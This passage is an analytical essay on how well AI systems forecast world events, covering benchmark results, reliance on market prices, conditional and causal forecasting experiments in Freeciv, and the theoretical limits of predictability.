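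Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, came close to beating the newer price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The author argues that these two need no correction because the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for scoring well on largely the same questions.

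The basic result has support beyond one pseudonymous analysis. As *The Copier Line* acknowledges, Karger and colleagues had already found that ForecastBench's most accurate models all had access to the crowd's forecast. Alur and colleagues found that the best of those early models, which could see the price, scored 0.109 on their set of market questions, so it too would have done better by repeating the price. *StakeBench* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, in which models read traders' comments and predict which way the odds will move. No model consistently beat a simple rule based on how much money traders had on each side. The exceptions were mostly on Manifold, where people bet play money.

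### How much AI adds to a price

A forecaster who loses to the market can still improve on it. Let *g* be the price, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome. The combined forecast *g* + *w*(*f* − *g*) has the best Brier score when

*w* = average of (*y* − *g*)(*f* − *g*) / average of (*f* − *g*)²

Suppose that events priced at 60% and forecast by the model at 80% happen 66% of the time. The price should then move 6 of the 20 points towards the model's forecast, so *w* is 0.3. If such events happen 60% of the time, *w* is zero and the model's disagreement with the price adds no information.

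Alur and colleagues estimated this weight on 322 busy prediction markets, with forecasts at five dates for each. Their system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. The best combination scored 0.106 and gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47), which means moving the price about a third of the way toward the system's forecast. These figures imply that the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points.

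On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best weight for the system was 0.87, and mixing in the market price didn't help. One likely reason for the difference is that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from small markets and play-money markets, whose prices are easier to improve on.

Tiwari and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tested four fairly small language models, without search, on 4,974 resolved questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, yet combining all four models with those forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. The improvement was 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on the crowd forecasting site INFER, but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where it could easily have been due to chance. The models' combined weight fell as participation rose, from 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03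 in the quarter with the most. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but it was not statistically significant.

*TimeSeek* (2026) also suggests that models do best relative to the market when it is unsure, on questions priced near 50%, and worst on those priced near 0% or 100%. The size of the models' errors correlated only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's, so the models and the market often went wrong on different questions.

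AI can probably add the most in narrow markets such as mention markets, where people bet on whether a speaker will use a certain word, for instance on a company's earnings call. A language model can read years of a company's transcripts in minutes, which few traders will have done. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that a cautious mixture of the market price and a model's revision of that price consistently beat the price alone.

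### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In the *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions, an AI system only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the AI wrote in its explanation for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed two starting points, Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from interest-rate futures. These are largely the same evidence, because Polymarket traders can also see the futures prices.

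Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. Even a perfect forecast could beat a market price of 92% by only 0.006 in Brier score, so this one meeting shows little. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that the newspaper found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024 and 2025. That covers about 16 meetings, and Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts, chose which findings to pass on. If the lead is real, people can still add information to one of the most closely watched markets in the world, while the AI system did not.

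### Whether resemblance means copying

The superforecasters on ForecastBench also had the market price for all 90 of their market questions, and some used it openly. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." They beat the AI systems of 2024 when both could see a price, so it would be unfair to dismiss an AI system for using one.

A forecast can also be close to the market price without being copied from it, since two good forecasters who read the same news should often agree. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and a forecaster can give a very unlikely event a 2% chance without seeing the market. One anonymous system in the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Its makers haven't published their prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether it copied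 the price.

GPT-4.5 repeated the exact number it was given on about a fifth of the questions, and similar models on ForecastBench did hardly better than 50% without that number. Copying is by far the best explanation for GPT-4.5's accuracy, but we can conclude less about Cassi's system, which scores well above what copying alone would score.

FutureEval is better evidence of independent forecasting, because its bots tied with the Pros without seeing the forecasts they might have copied. Some bots do look for similar questions on prediction markets, though, and the Pros are free to do the same.

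### Claims of trading profits

Consistent trading profits would be strong evidence that a forecaster has information the market price doesn't reflect. Astral Codex Ten reports two forecasting companies' claims of such profits. The founder of Preseen said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the whole market rises or falls. Neither claim is supported by published trading records.

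The Kalshi claim would be hard to explain by luck alone. In a fair market, no betting strategy can turn $35 into $2 million with a probability above 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. If many thousands of people run trading bots and only the winners tell their stories, one of them could plausibly get this lucky, but the probability is low enough to take the claim seriously if the records confirm it.

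Such profits might still come from speed. On a small market, the price can stay out of date for hours after a news report, and a program that checks hundreds of markets will find many such prices. The program would have information that the price did not yet reflect, but only because nobody else had bothered to trade on it. This also explains why the profits run out. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits on Kalshi and competitors had arrived with similar systems.

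Plain language models have done badly as traders. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) summarises an experiment in which six leading models each traded with $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. In the original study, *Prediction Arena* (2026), the same models also traded on Polymarket. Over one month they lost an average of 1.1% there and 22.6% on Kalshi, so the results seem to depend heavily on the platform and on which markets the models chose. Losses also don't prove that the forecasts were bad, because a trader who correctly values a 60-cent contract at 61 cents still loses on average if fees and the gap between buying and selling prices come to two cents.

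### Questions without a published forecast

Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A company that wants to know whether its own project will finish by June has no market price to look up.

Without prices or news, ForecastBench's own models were close to useless on market questions. But in its October 2025 update, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best models without prices or tools were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on these questions, compared with 0.015 for models that could use both. This is compatible with Vaticinus Research's finding that newer models add nothing to the price, because a model can get better at inferring what traders already know without finding any new information.

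Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.085 with access to news but not market prices. AI systems have also passed the superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, most of which have no market. Those questions come with a long series of past figures that a forecaster can use instead of published opinion, so results on them are a poor guide to performance on one-off questions that have neither.

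On Astral Codex Ten's question about halving respiratory infections by 2040, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, FutureSearch's gave 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring only if the forecasters reached their numbers independently. The two AI systems may use the same underlying models and draw on many of the same articles, and all three answers could be wrong together.

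A better experiment would use questions from inside organisations, where the evidence is in private documents and nobody has published a forecast. Researchers could give people and AI systems the same documents, withhold all outside opinions, and compare their scores once the outcomes are known.

### Markets made up of AI forecasters

So far, the market prices that AI systems borrow have come mostly from human traders. If AI systems come to do most of the trading, those prices will increasingly reflect their own forecasts.

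How much this matters depends on whether the models' errors differ. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research showing that models with similar training data, designs or prompts tend to fail on the same questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents traded with one another on 50 questions. They were all correct or all incorrect much more often than independent traders would have been. The formula for shared evidence implies that ten traders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent traders, and that a million such traders provide no more than two independent ones.

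AI traders may also lack information that only people directly involved in events have. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a study of 664 laboratory markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what individual traders knew privately. AI systems that read the same public sources would bring public news into prices faster, but they would not know what a negotiator had heard in a closed meeting unless someone told them.

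Bots that rely partly on the market price can also be slower to correct mistakes. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, but one bot misreads a report and buys until the price is 65%. The other bots each put a weight of 0.7 on the price and 0.3 on their own estimate of 60%. They forecast about 63.5%, so they sell only until the price falls to that level. Each round of trading removes 30% of the remaining error in log odds, so about 17% of the original error is left after five rounds. If every bot copied the price, the mistake would stay until the outcome was known.

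A trader who ignores the price and does independent research can profit by correcting such mistakes, but only if the profit covers the cost of the research. On a market where only a few hundred dollars are at stake, an error shared by most of the bots could last a long time, and a benchmark that scored AI systems against that market's price would partly be comparing AI forecasts with other AI forecasts.

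## Whether forecasting skill in AI is general

Researchers can also learn what a forecasting score measures by comparing a system's forecasting with its other abilities. If forecasting draws on general reasoning, models that reason better should forecast better, and models that forecast well should also handle unfamiliar kinds of questions.

### Accuracy and general ability

In 2024 Karger and colleagues compared language models' Brier scores on ForecastBench with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The correlation was −0.68, so models whose answers people preferred tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. Brier scores had a similar correlation, −0.67, with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a Brier score about 0.028 lower. However, the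 p-value of 0.046 implies that the compute correlation is based on only about nine models. The researchers also extended the trend to estimate how much compute a model would need to match superforecasters, but the 95% interval, from about 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁸ operations, is too wide to be of much use.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a similar figure for newer models. Across 23 models, accuracy on ForecastBench has a correlation of 0.68 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of general ability.

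They also wrote new questions about Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which countries found cities, research technologies and fight wars. Computer players control every country. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and then answers questions such as whether a country will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. No newspaper or prediction market covers these games, so there are no published forecasts to copy. The correlation between accuracy and the capabilities index was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.48 over all time spans. So the link between general ability and forecasting isn't only because better models are more able to find other people's forecasts.

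Experiments that vary only how much work a single model does are stronger evidence that reasoning helps. Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots, and in every pair the bot with the higher reasoning setting won. Bosse and colleagues had a model break questions into sub-questions before forecasting, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

This evidence supports the modest claim that better reasoners usually forecast better. The correlations across language models are much larger than the 0.22 correlation between intelligence and accuracy that Mellers and colleagues found in human volunteers, probably because the models differ from one another far more than the volunteers did.

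A correlation between general ability and forecasting skill across models can't show that forecasting *requires* general ability. Among children, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words, but children don't need to be tall to learn words. Newer language models likewise reason better, know more facts and have read more recent news, and any of these could explain their better forecasts. To test whether general ability is necessary, researchers would have to look for systems that forecast well without it. Few such systems appear in the samples studied, because developers rarely try to build them.

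### Where more capable models forecast worse

On one kind of problem, the correlation runs the other way. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked about 30 models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing, such as cases in an epidemic. The models gave a range of possible values instead of a single probability. The researchers scored these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

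CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the probability the forecaster gives to the value being *z* or less, *y* is the actual value, and the term in square brackets equals 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the value be *z* or less?" over every possible *z*, and a lower total is better.

Suppose a disease is causing 1,000 cases a day. Two forecasters each give a 70% chance that the figure will fall to 500 and a 30% chance that it will keep growing. If it grows, one expects it to reach 5,000 and the other 5 million. If it falls to 500, both get a Brier score of 0.09 on whether there will be more than 2,000 cases a day, but their CRPS values are 405 (0.09 × 4,500) and about 450,000 (0.09 × 4,999,500).

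In the table, a positive correlation means that models with a higher capabilities index had better CRPS values.

| What the models forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv games, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv games, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
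| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 3 years on from 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Simulated epidemics that peak and decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |

The stronger models recognised accelerating growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their forecast range. When growth stopped, the top of the range was far too high. Steady growth with the same kind of drop did not cause the problem, because extending a straight line leads to a much smaller error. The researchers also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both greater size and this training made the errors worse.

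On the Freeciv games, the more capable models had worse CRPS values at long range but better Brier scores at the same range. Most forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, so a model could rise in their rankings while becoming less reliable about how bad an epidemic might get.

The evidence does not establish that general ability harms forecasting. CRPS measures errors in the units of the series, so a few enormous overestimates can dominate a model's average. Most of the real-world tests also gave the models numbers without saying what they measured, which removed context a good reasoner would use. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date in the Covid-19 test, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39.

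Naming the subject made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. Not using this relevant knowledge was a failure of the judgment that forecasting is supposed to demonstrate.

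### What small trained models imply

Some small models have forecast about as well as much larger ones, though this may not prove that forecasting doesn't need general intelligence. In July 2026, the forecasting company Lightning Rod (2026) announced that its Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth on ForecastBench. It scored 67.7 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. Earlier models trained on outcomes, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, had matched much larger models or leading models of their time.

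Some of Foresight-v3's score may come from the market prices that ForecastBench supplies. Lightning Rod's announcement gives only the overall score, so we can't tell how much the model contributed beyond those prices.

A small model can also still have broad knowledge, because outcome training starts from a base model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Turtel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model learned from about 110,000 resolved events. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit of information, so all the outcomes together contain at most 110,000 bits, or about 14 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short story. That is enough to teach a model how much to trust different kinds of evidence and how far to move from a base rate, but its knowledge of what a central bank is or how coalition governments fall must have come from the base model.

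Small trained models therefore show that good forecasting takes less computing power than the largest models use, but not that such forecasting is possible without general ability, because their base models already had a good deal of it. A model that could write programs and summarise court rulings before forecasting training can presumably still do both afterwards, although forecasting scores alone can't confirm this.

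A forecasting score is weaker evidence of general intelligence if further training improves a model's forecasts much more than its other abilities. Two models with the same Brier score may then differ greatly in those other abilities. Bosse and colleagues' description of forecasting as an "ungameable" measure is hard to reconcile with this, since a developer can raise the score by training a model specifically to forecast.

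### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. Governments and companies often need such forecasts to see what might follow from a decision.

For example, someone in 2025 might have asked whether the US economy would be bad in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 midterms. Alexander points out that a bad economy before the election could help the Democrats, as the party out of power, and then continue after they won. Suppose the winner has no effect on the economy and the figures are as follows.

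| Economy before the election | Chance | Democrats win | Bad economy a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 40% | 10% |

The Democrats win in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. In 32 of those 56 percentage points the economy was already bad, so the chance of a bad economy later, given a Democratic win, is

(0.32 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.10) / 0.56 ≈ 44%

The same calculation for a Republican win gives 21%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to treat the difference between them as the effect of voting Democratic. The earlier economy is a confounder, meaning that it is a cause of both events.

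Alexander reports that around the end of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether AI's accuracy on ordinary questions carried over to conditional questions. Models then did significantly worse on the conditional ones, and seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question was. Researchers he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. These are second-hand impressions, and the institute was still preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

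Older results from ForecastBench are consistent with this. Half of its original questions for AI combined two events, for example whether share prices would reach a record and whether the US would enter a recession. The chance of both events is closely related to a conditional forecast:

P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*)

When Karger and colleagues included combined questions, the best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters scored 0.076, a gap of 0.054, compared with 0.026 on single questions. The superforecasters didn't answer the combined questions themselves. The researchers multiplied their separate forecasts as if the two events were independent, which probably made the superforecasters look less accurate than if they had answered directly. But these results are from 2024, and the language models of late 2026 are much stronger.

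FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example from a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The model put the chance of a disaster in which AI causes more than $1 billion of damage at 62% if the US passed a law by the end of 2026 to pause the training of advanced AI, and at 8% if it didn't. It explained that Congress would pass such a law so quickly only after some great shock, which would also make such damage more likely. The answer clearly reflects the conditional question. But one well-reasoned answer doesn't measure accuracy, and FutureSearch chose this one to advertise a different product. The 62% forecast will probably never be scored, since the model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing.

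### Causal forecasts and the Freeciv experiments

A causal forecast is the probability of an event if someone brings another event about, all else unchanged. When the forecaster knows the confounder, they can calculate a causal forecast from conditional ones by giving each state of the economy its original weight, whoever wins:

P(bad economy later) = 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 34%

The answer is 34% for either party, so the election has no effect. Real questions may have ten or more confounders. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations to forecast, which would exhaust a human team but be little work for an AI system. According to Alexander, at least one company uses a method like this, although nobody has studied how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out an important confounder, which can happen even when many factors are included.

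FutureSearch takes a less formal approach. Its system prompts the model to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option, including other people's reactions. The company limits this to decisions that one person will make soon and can't easily reverse, and that person must supply the background. A charity's decision about a grant usually fits. FutureSearch calls the underlying forecaster validated, but its track record is on ordinary questions, which don't test whether it can predict what each option would cause.

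Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using the game Freeciv. They copy a saved game at the moment of the forecast, make one change, let the game continue, and score the forecasts against what happens in the changed game.

Two pilot experiments used this method. One switched a country's government to a republic and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. In both experiments, each of the nine main models made forecasts that were, on average, closer to what happened when it was told about the change.

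That result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. In the sample game that the researchers published, the richest country had 455 gold at turn 60, so adding 500 would more than double its wealth. Several questions were about the size of treasuries, and a model could improve those forecasts with simple addition. Forecasting the effects of a change of government requires more understanding of how the game develops. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary game but 0.360 with the switch to a republic, which is much worse than always saying 50%. It scored 0.165 with an added condition that changed nothing, so the conditional wording wasn't the problem.

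The researchers describe these experiments as demonstrations. A more informative experiment would replay both versions of a game many times with different random events. If a country survives in 60% of the unchanged games and 75% of the changed ones, the effect is 15 percentage points, and a good causal forecaster's probabilities for the two versions should differ by about that much. This would test whether a model can estimate the effect, whereas the result of a single replay also depends on luck.

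Training can probably improve a model's ability to predict the effects of actions. In *What-If Analysis of Large Language Models*, researchers trained a model to predict how actions would change the state of *Honor of Kings*, a multiplayer battle game. It reached 74.2% accuracy, a 27% improvement on its base model. This result doesn't show whether practice in one game helps with economic policy. The strategy game Freeciv, for example, has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, while governments and voters change their behaviour when a policy changes.

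### Consistency across related questions

Conditional forecasts also offer a way to check forecasts before anything has happened, because probabilities have to fit together. The overall chance of an event must equal

P(*B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*B* given not *A*)

Opus 5's three figures imply that the overall chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster is 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08, or about 8.8%. If the model gave 20% when asked about the disaster alone, at least one of its forecasts would have to be wrong.

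Such checks are most useful for distant events, where nobody can wait for the outcome. They have revealed errors, for example in OpenForecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite. De Neufville wrote in August 2026 that AI forecasters understood that probabilities should add up to 100%, but sometimes misapplied probability and missed connections that other forecasters would make. He acknowledged that human forecasters also make these mistakes.

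Consistency is a much lower standard than accuracy, though. Someone who gave a 1% chance to a disaster whose true chance is 30% could keep every related forecast in line with the 1%. Inconsistent forecasts do show that the forecaster lacks a single coherent picture of how events depend on each other, but a coherent picture can still be wrong.

### Distant and unfamiliar events

ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but most of the evidence so far comes from much shorter forecasts. Its first round was in July 2024, so even the three-year forecasts from that round won't resolve until July 2027. So the comparisons between AI and superforecasters can't show how well either would predict events in 2035.

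The strategy game Freeciv is a partial substitute, because a computer can play hundreds of turns straight away. Averaged over nine models, the Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' averages at the two longer ranges. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, averaged 0.220 over all ranges. The models made almost no errors on questions about the current state of the game, so they had understood the reports.

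Related models do well on questions about the news, so these poor results fit the view that much of AI's forecasting skill comes from familiar subjects and published opinion. But people may not do any better. When ten members of the public forecast 24 numerical questions about two of the games, their average forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over five ranges. The games may be hard for anyone to predict from a report, or this group may be a weak comparison. The models also date from 2025 and had no training on these questions.

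### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a good test of how forecasters handle unprecedented events, because there are few earlier cases to count. Alexander argues that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems, six of which were still open at the time of the forecast.

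On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Problems, Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the agents found a case in which the equations for fluid flow "blow up". The proof has been checked in the computer language Lean. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of a second Millennium Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI. Alexander had cited the 5% forecast as a failure the day before, so he was referring to Navier–Stokes. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), the Clay institute has not yet awarded a prize for either solution because its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and a two-year review.

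A 5% forecast for an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so this miss alone would be weak evidence. But the same expectation was common. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was December 2035. That date is not yet wrong, because the question has stricter rules, including that the AI system must work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

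Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten extended a trend and expected AI to match top Pros in about six months, though it noted that several people in the field thought this was too cautious. The bot team had already nearly tied with the Pros in Metaculus's spring tournament, which ended in April, but the results weren't published until September.

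Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers some evidence on the other side. The median forecast for the year's best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for two programming and research benchmarks were also right or fairly close, but the median was about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. These errors were much smaller than the one about the Millennium Problems.

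Forecasting a benchmark score a year ahead mostly means extrapolating a trend, but there is no useful trend for forecasting when a famous conjecture will be proved, because the proof is a single event. A forecaster who starts from the base rate would note that people had solved one Millennium Problem in 26 years. Starting from the base rate works well on most political questions, where the status quo usually continues.

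Stronger models made the opposite mistake in Merrill and colleagues' experiments, where they expected growth to continue and it stopped. No general rule about whether to trust trends would have fixed both errors. The forecaster has to work out why the quantity is growing and what might stop it. AI's failure on the Millennium Problem shows that a record of accurate forecasts on ordinary questions is a poor guarantee of accuracy about a new technology. Human superforecasters also got the problem wrong, so the failure doesn't show that AI lacks something people have.

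### Why mathematics came first

By the end of November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament, the best bots only matched the pro forecasters.

The comparison between forecasting and mathematics uses very different standards. Matching ten Pros is a much lower bar than solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. The comparison could be read as showing that forecasting is harder, which would fit the idea that it requires the widest possible understanding of the world. But if the best possible forecasts are only slightly more accurate than the Pros', even a vastly more intelligent system would look about equal to them.

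The amount of effort also differed greatly. According to Daily Baltic, about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. FutureSearch's forecaster cost $1.68 per question in Liptay and colleagues' tests, so $10 million would pay for about six million forecasts, and nobody has reported spending that much on a single forecast.

Even if somebody did, the money would probably buy less in forecasting than in mathematics. A mathematician can check a finished proof, so only one attempt in thousands needs to succeed. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be above 99.99%. With 10,000 forecasts of the same event, nobody can tell which is best until the event has happened. The forecaster can only average them, which removes random errors but leaves any error they share.

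The same difference affects training. Lean can check a proof soon after a model writes it, but a forecast can't be scored until the event resolves weeks or months later, and a single outcome is only noisy evidence of how good the forecast was. Bosse and colleagues point out that distinguishing a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60% takes many questions. If 70% is correct, the better forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is 0.01 per question, and about 340 independent questions are needed for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

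Slow and noisy feedback is a better explanation than difficulty alone, but it is incomplete. Developers can train on past events instead of waiting for new outcomes, and AI forecasters improved very quickly between 2025 and 2026 despite the noise. If feedback is the main obstacle, more resolved questions and better backtests should let the bots clearly outperform the Pros, but their scores should level off however good the training becomes if the Pros are already near the limit. Two near ties in a row are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

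In 2025, de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting because they did not seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge on their own. In August 2026, before either Millennium proof, he wrote that this was clearly no longer true, since they could solve important open problems in mathematics. His change of mind also followed several strong tournament results.

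Mathematical ability is only indirect evidence about forecasting ability, because proving a theorem doesn't require a sense of how a finance minister will respond to a bad poll. De Neufville's other reason is more directly about forecasting. He used to think that AI would lose to people because it lacks the judgment that comes from living in the world. He now thinks that human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can instead look up the base rates and do the analysis, finishing in half an hour what would take him a week.

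If he is right, AI forecasters have matched people partly by being more thorough. That agrees with the research on human volunteers, in which frequent updating and time spent predicted accuracy better than intelligence did. It would also make a forecasting record weaker evidence of general reasoning, because a week's worth of careful research on every question can do much to make up for ordinary judgment. Thoroughness should help least when there is little to look up, as with questions about the later turns of a Freeciv game or the first effects of a new technology.

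## How predictable world events are, and how much room is left above human level

More thorough research improves a forecast only up to a point, because some of what decides an event hasn't happened yet or leaves no trace that anyone can find. Irreducible uncertainty is the error that even the best possible forecaster would make with the available information. If elite human forecasters are already close to that limit, AI may never do much better than its near ties with the Pros in 2026, but if they are far from it, AI could soon become much more accurate than they are.

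### The lowest possible score

Suppose that half the questions in a set concern events with a true chance of 90%, and half concern events with a true chance of 60%. A perfect forecaster gives exactly those probabilities. The expected Brier score for an event with chance *p* is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the first half and 0.24 for the second. The average is

(0.09 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.165

No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to do better on these questions. A score of 0.175 on them is close to the best possible, but it would be poor on questions where the lowest possible average is 0.05. Nobody knows the true chances of real events, so nobody can tell from a score alone how much room is left for improvement.

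The lowest possible score also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose the 60% events are parliamentary votes, and a private count of members' intentions would show that half of the votes have a 90% chance of passing and the other half a 30% chance. With that count, the best expected score on the votes falls from 0.24 to 0.15 (the average of 0.09 and 0.21), and the best expected score on the whole set falls from 0.165 to 0.12. A forecaster with only public information could not match these expected scores, however well it reasoned.

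Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide expected squared error in the same way:

expected error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among cases that look identical in the data. Learning error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the true average outcome for such cases. Better reasoning can reduce only the learning error, while better data can reduce the irreducible error too.

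In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that calling an outcome unpredictable makes no sense without saying what information the forecaster has. They also argue that nobody can know when a forecaster has reached the limit of predictability, because nobody can measure the irreducible error directly.

However, if combining a forecaster's predictions with a second set of forecasts improves the score, the forecaster has not reached the limit. On busy prediction markets, for example, combining Alur and colleagues' AI forecasts with the market price improved the score from 0.111 to 0.106. Sampling error aside, the lowest possible score on those questions was therefore 0.106 or less, so there was room to improve on the market by at least 0.005. This result does not set a maximum for that improvement.

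### Chaos and reactions to forecasts

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every object and every force acting on it. For such an intellect, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that chaos would prevent this for any forecaster whose measurements are even slightly inexact. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the initial error is *e*, it grows at rate *λ*, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, then the forecast lasts for a time

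*t* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*E* / *e*)

If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement in measurement precision makes the forecast last only about 6.6 days longer. Quantum physics rules out perfect measurements, so even unlimited intelligence could not extend the forecast forever. Heninger and Johnson put the limit for weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place are more accurate.

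Those averages remain useful because the frequency of events in a chaotic system is often predictable even when particular events are not. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on 3 March 2030, but anyone with past weather records can give a good probability. Base rates work the same way in politics, unless the frequencies themselves change unpredictably, as they also do in some chaotic systems.

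It isn't clear how far chaos limits political forecasting. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons can behave chaotically, but consider it an open question whether the brain as a whole does. Some political events depend on tiny physical differences. In July 2024 a gunman's bullet grazed Donald Trump's ear at a rally, and a slightly different path could have changed that year's election. But many small disturbances have no lasting effect. A candidate 20 points ahead the week before an election will usually win whatever happens at the last rally.

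Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts. Suppose a government takes more precautions against a coup when the published forecast *q* is higher, so that the chance of a coup is 0.8 − 0.5*q*. If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance is 80%, and a forecaster who privately knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Publishing 80% would cut the chance to 40% and make the forecast wrong. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 53%, with an expected score of 0.25, so publication makes the coup less likely but harder to predict.

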